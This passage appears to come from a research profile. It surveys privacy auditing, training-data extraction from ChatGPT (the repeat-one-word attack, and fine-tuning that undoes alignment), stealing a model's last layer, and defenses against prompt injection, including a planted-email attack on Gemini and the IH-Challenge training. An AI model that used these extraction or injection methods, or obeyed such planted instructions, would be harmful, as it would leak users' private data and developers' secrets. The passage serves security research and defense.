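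The difficulty is that all the canaries affect the same model, so the guesses are not independent. Earlier researchers had tested many records at once and simply assumed independence. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proved that the method is valid without it. They went through the canaries one by one and showed that the limit holds for each, whatever happened with those before it. The number of correct answers among *r* guesses can therefore do no better than *r* flips of a biased coin, apart from a correction for δ:

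$$\Pr[\text{at least } v \text{ correct}] \le \Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\left(r, \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\right) \ge v\right] + O(\delta)$$

If ε is 1.1, for example, an auditor can expect at most 75 correct answers out of 100. Getting 90 right would be so unlikely that the auditor could reject the claim that ε is 1.1.

The main experiment used 5,000 canaries in the 50,000-image CIFAR-10 training set. At ε = 8, this lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%, so a developer could audit a model and still use it. The table compares the results with those of the two-run audit on the same type of network. In both audits, the auditor observed every step of training and inserted gradients.

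| Proven ε | Two runs, standard intervals | Two runs, Bayesian intervals | One run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 1.2 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.5 |

Some of the gap comes from a trade-off in how many guesses the auditor makes. More guesses reduce the role of chance, but they include less certain cases. In a simulation with 100,000 canaries and a true ε of 4.38, the best number of guesses was 1,510. Of these, 1,439 were right, which let the auditor show an ε of only 2.675. Some of the gap also arises because the proof has to cover contrived algorithms that occasionally reveal many canaries at once. Steinke and colleagues concluded that their analysis could not be improved much unless the auditor assumes more about the algorithm.

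Auditors still use the coin-flip procedure but can get tighter results by assuming bell-shaped noise, as in the two-run audit, according to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), a paper on designing better canaries. Another variant, from 2024, puts the canaries into small groups, trains the model on one from each group, and has the auditor guess which one was used. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that the variant's developers obtained better estimates from a single run.

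One-run audits are still weakest when the auditor sees only the finished model. Adding canaries helps only up to a point, because the model cannot memorize them all, and adding ordinary training data makes the result worse. LiRA cannot help because it needs reference models. *UniAud* (2025) criticizes such audits for possibly understating the risk when outsiders cannot inspect the training and most need a reliable test.

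Better attacks can close part of this gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the auditor choose the model's starting parameters, which the guarantee permits. With a proven ε of 10, they measured 6.95 on a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 4.96 on the full dataset. Earlier black-box audits therefore found low values partly because their attacks were weak. But a real attacker can rarely choose the starting parameters, so a model may still leak less in ordinary use than in these audits.

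### Membership inference on language models

Large language models are an obvious use for one-run audits, because training one even once is so expensive. But a weak audit result is hard to interpret. Earlier membership inference attacks on language models often did no better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little about their training data. Some studies had reported high success, but their non-members were texts from after the model's training, so an attack could succeed by recognizing newer text.

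Hayes and colleagues addressed this by training the reference models that LiRA needs. They used 128 for each attack, since doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%. The largest experiment covered 100 million texts, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. LiRA's modest success in ordinary training suggests that earlier attacks did poorly partly because they were weak, and partly because membership in a large dataset is hard to detect when the model sees each text once.

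Bigger models were not consistently easier to attack. The attack scored 0.699 on a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 on one with 489 million and 0.553 on one with about a billion. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The team had expected roughly equal scores because they increased the training data in proportion to model size, and they could not fully explain the differences. Texts used late in training tended to be easier to identify.

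These scores are averages over all false positive rates, the kind of measure that Nasr and his co-authors had argued against in 2021. Hayes and colleagues chose this measure mainly because it is easier to display, and they also gave some results at fixed low false positive rates. A few texts may still be easy to identify when the average is modest, so the average does not guarantee privacy for any individual text.

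## Extracting data from language models and testing their defenses

### Two measures of memorization

By 2023 researchers had two ways of measuring how much training data a language model had memorized, and the results were very different. One was to give a model the beginning of a training text and see whether it produced the true continuation. Given about 50 tokens (words or parts of words), many models could do this for roughly 1% of their training data. Researchers call such text "discoverably" memorized, but only someone who already has the training data can run the test. The other was to measure how much text an outsider without the data could prompt the model to produce, which is called "extractably" memorized text. An attack of this kind from 2021 had recovered 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, about 0.00001% of its training data.

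In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked whether the attack was as weak as it had seemed, or whether its inventors had failed to recognize most of what they extracted. The 2021 team had checked outputs by hand with Google searches. Nasr and colleagues reused the attack, which prompts a model with short snippets of ordinary web text, but automated the checking. They counted output as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens, roughly 38 words, appeared word for word in the training data. To rule out coincidental matches, they compared one of the largest training datasets with news articles written after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to set a safe threshold.

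Some developers publish their training data, so the team could search it directly. For other models, they merged four large public datasets into a nine-terabyte corpus of web text. They sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a computer could look up a passage much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. This took three weeks on one large machine. A match in the corpus is strong evidence that a model memorized the passage, but the lack of a match means little because the real training data may include text that the corpus lacks.

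The table shows what the attack recovered when each model generated a billion tokens. The team checked the output of the first three models against their actual training data and the output of the others against the corpus.

| Model | Parameters | Share of output copied | Distinct 50-token passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 7 billion | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
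| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.515% | 1,322,674 |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 0.122% | 199,520 |

The old attack had therefore worked far better than anyone could tell at the time. Larger models generally leaked more than smaller ones from the same family. A billion tokens of output did not reveal everything the models could leak. GPT-Neo leaked over 30 million distinct passages when it generated 500 times as much output.

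The team also compared the two measures on GPT-Neo. The attack had extracted just over a third of 5,010 passages that the model could complete from their true beginnings, plus 618 that the completion test missed. The completion test is thus a reasonable guide to what an outsider could get from models that simply continue whatever text they receive, but it was a poor guide for ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT

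At first ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing. Only 0.02% of the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version the team studied, matched the corpus, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the conversational training. Alignment training turns a text predictor into a chatbot by rewarding helpful answers and teaching the model to decline some requests. A chatbot replies to a snippet of web text instead of continuing it, so the old attack no longer worked.

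Nasr found a way around this in July 2023, and the paper's contributions statement credits him with the discovery. When asked to repeat a single word endlessly, the model did so for a while and then began producing unrelated text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data. The share of copied output rose 150-fold, to about 3%.

With $200 worth of queries, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. The longest had over 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included whole poems, computer code and people's contact details. Of 15,000 outputs that the team examined, 16.9% contained personal information that also appeared in the corpus. The true amount of copying was probably higher, because much of the copied text was missing from the corpus. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found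 150 online, but only 70 were in the corpus. They guessed that an attacker who spent more could extract about a gigabyte, but this assumes that ChatGPT behaves like GPT-Neo.

To find out how alignment had affected the memorized text, Nasr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Instruct model the beginnings of the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed only 3.5% of the passages exactly, although it had produced all of them during the attack. The Instruct model completed 75%. Alignment had left the text in the model but mostly kept it from appearing in response to normal prompts. A developer who ran the completion test on the finished chatbot would have concluded that it was safe, but testing the base model before alignment would probably have revealed the problem.

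The team told OpenAI on August 30, seven weeks after the discovery, and waited 90 days before publishing. Other people had noticed the strange behavior in early August and posted about it, but did not realize they were looking at training data.

The original method no longer worked by the time a revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR. In that version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) warned that the general weakness remained. They had spent $113 to recover text from 23 of the training documents for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also raised the number of passages extracted in the original $200 ChatGPT attack to 27,171, though their introduction still gives the older figure.

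The revised paper's second attack was more effective. The team undid the chatbot training using OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which lets customers train its models further on their own examples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 passages from the first attack, 16.9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output was memorized text, none of it from those passages. The share was 4.3% after fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary documents from a public dataset. GPT-4, which had resisted the first attack, reached 11.4%. The experiments cost $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. Nasr and colleagues expected this weakness to be harder to fix, because OpenAI would have to change the fine-tuning service significantly.

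Image generators also memorize their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than a thousand training images, including photographs of individual people. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), which Nasr's former co-author A. Feder Cooper submitted, reports that copyrighted text could still be extracted from commercial language models in August and September 2025, despite their safeguards. GPT-4.1 took many more attempts and eventually refused to continue, in one case after about 4% of the text.

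### Stealing part of a model

An attacker might also want the model itself. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), including Nasr, recovered the last layer of two commercial language models through ordinary paid queries.

To choose the next token, a language model first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden vector *g*. The last layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

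$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers in the hidden vector. The scores therefore cannot all vary independently, and this reveals the size of the hidden vector.

Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and its last layer computes the four scores as *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* − *b*. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the right-hand column:

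| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| first | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| third | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The third list of scores is twice the first minus the second. Any further prompt the attacker sends will also produce a list that is some combination of the first two. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is two, so the hidden vector has two numbers.

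With a real model, the attacker collects more lists than the hidden vector could have numbers and computes their rank. Rounding errors make every list look slightly independent of the others, so the attacker looks for the point where the independent part suddenly shrinks to almost nothing. This gave the vector's size to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, the attack found 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

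An attacker can also recover *W* from the same lists, but only up to an unknown change of coordinates. For example, doubling every hidden number and halving every entry in *W* would leave the scores unchanged, so the attacker cannot tell which version the company uses.

The team knew of no company that showed customers the full list of scores. But OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The team combined these features to reconstruct the full list a few tokens at a time. OpenAI approved the experiments in advance and confirmed that the sizes were correct.

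| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. They did not try it on the other three models, to keep those weights secure. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. The abstract's estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo holds only for the cheaper of the two versions.

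The attack recovers nothing from the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation. It depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the nonlinear steps before it. They knew of no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. The hidden size is more informative, since it often tracks a model's total size, which companies keep secret. The researchers were surprised that anyone could steal exact parameters from a commercial model at all.

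According to the team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial services. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine the two features, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the likelihood of individual tokens, so its models were not vulnerable. ICML lists the study among its best papers of 2024.

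### The case for adaptive attacks

Alignment had seemed to protect ChatGPT's training data because researchers had tested it with attacks designed for other models. Adversarial regularization had failed for a similar reason. Nasr's more recent work on defenses is mostly about avoiding this mistake. Much of it concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

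Nasr and thirteen colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025). In the report's scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarize new emails, one of which comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages. Gemini might obey because models do not reliably distinguish the user's instructions from text they are only supposed to process. The attacker does not know what the private messages say and needs an instruction that works on many users, so the team develops attacks on invented conversations and private data, then tests them on new examples. An attack succeeds if the model tries to send the private information to the attacker.

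Shi and colleagues mainly conclude that such tests have to be adaptive, because many defenses withstood a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to them. Google DeepMind therefore continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini. Shi and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions are sometimes easier to attack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Training on attacks made Gemini more resistant without noticeably harming its other abilities, but they do not consider this sufficient, since nobody can list every possible attack. They recommend further protections around the model. They tested the model without those protections, so an attack that worked in the tests might fail against the actual product.

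*The Attacker Moves Second*, published five months later, extended the argument to the whole research field. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses it covered, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued that researchers usually test a defense against a fixed list of known attacks, or against weak automated ones not designed for that defense. A good score on a fixed list shows only that the defense stops existing attacks. Once a developer releases a defense, attackers can study it, change their approach when something fails and spend a lot of time and money.

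Adaptive testing takes more work than fixed tests, and the result depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are, which makes it hard to compare defenses from different papers. Fixed tests are still an easy way to weed out bad defenses. A failed adaptive attack does not prove that a defense is secure, just as a privacy audit that finds no leak does not prove that a model is private. But if the attackers really tried, their failure is much better evidence of security than passing a fixed test.

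### IH-Challenge

At OpenAI, Nasr worked on a defense, IH-Challenge. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's version ranks the company's system messages first, then instructions from the developer who builds an application on the model, then the user's, then text from tools such as a search engine. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it conflicts with no higher-ranking one. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it but still answer the user's other questions.

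Training a model to do this is hard. If another language model grades the answers, the model being trained may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. If the tasks are difficult, a wrong answer may result from the difficulty rather than the conflict. And a model can score well on secrecy tasks by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore chose simple tasks that a short computer program can grade, such as "include the word 'kiwi'" or "never reveal this PIN". They also included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusals of these as failures.

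Each task has a high-ranking instruction, a grading program and a blank for the conflicting message. During training, a second language model without safety guardrails fills in the blank. It tries a message on the model in training, learns from the grading program whether the attack worked, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that passed more likely. As the model in training improves, the second model has to find harder messages.

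After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. With a safety policy in the system message, its rate of unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed, but it did somewhat worse in ordinary conversation, where judges preferred its answers to those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%. Training without the harmless requests produced slightly higher robustness, at 95.7%, but made the model refuse far more legitimate requests.

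Most of the 16 benchmarks use fixed attacks, so the 94.1% does not meet the standard that Nasr and his co-authors had set five months earlier. But Guo and colleagues also ran two adaptive tests. In one, they trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning against the finished GPT-5-Mini, a method they took partly from *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attacks rarely worked at first, but their success rate rose steadily during training.

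In the other test, 127 people could revise their attacks as often as they liked and shared a bounty, usually $510, for breaking a given type of task. They succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained version, even though they made more attempts against the latter. When a second copy of the model checked the answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1%. On the fixed benchmarks, this check had added little robustness to the trained model and made it less useful, so fixed tests can underestimate a defense as well as overestimate it.

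Both adaptive tests used only IH-Challenge's own tasks, which resemble the ones the model had trained on. The results are good evidence that the training makes the model harder to attack on those tasks, but weaker evidence that it protects against prompt injection in real products. GPT-5-Mini improved from 44% to a perfect score on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test, which includes attempts to make the model send malicious emails, but that test uses a fixed set of attacks.
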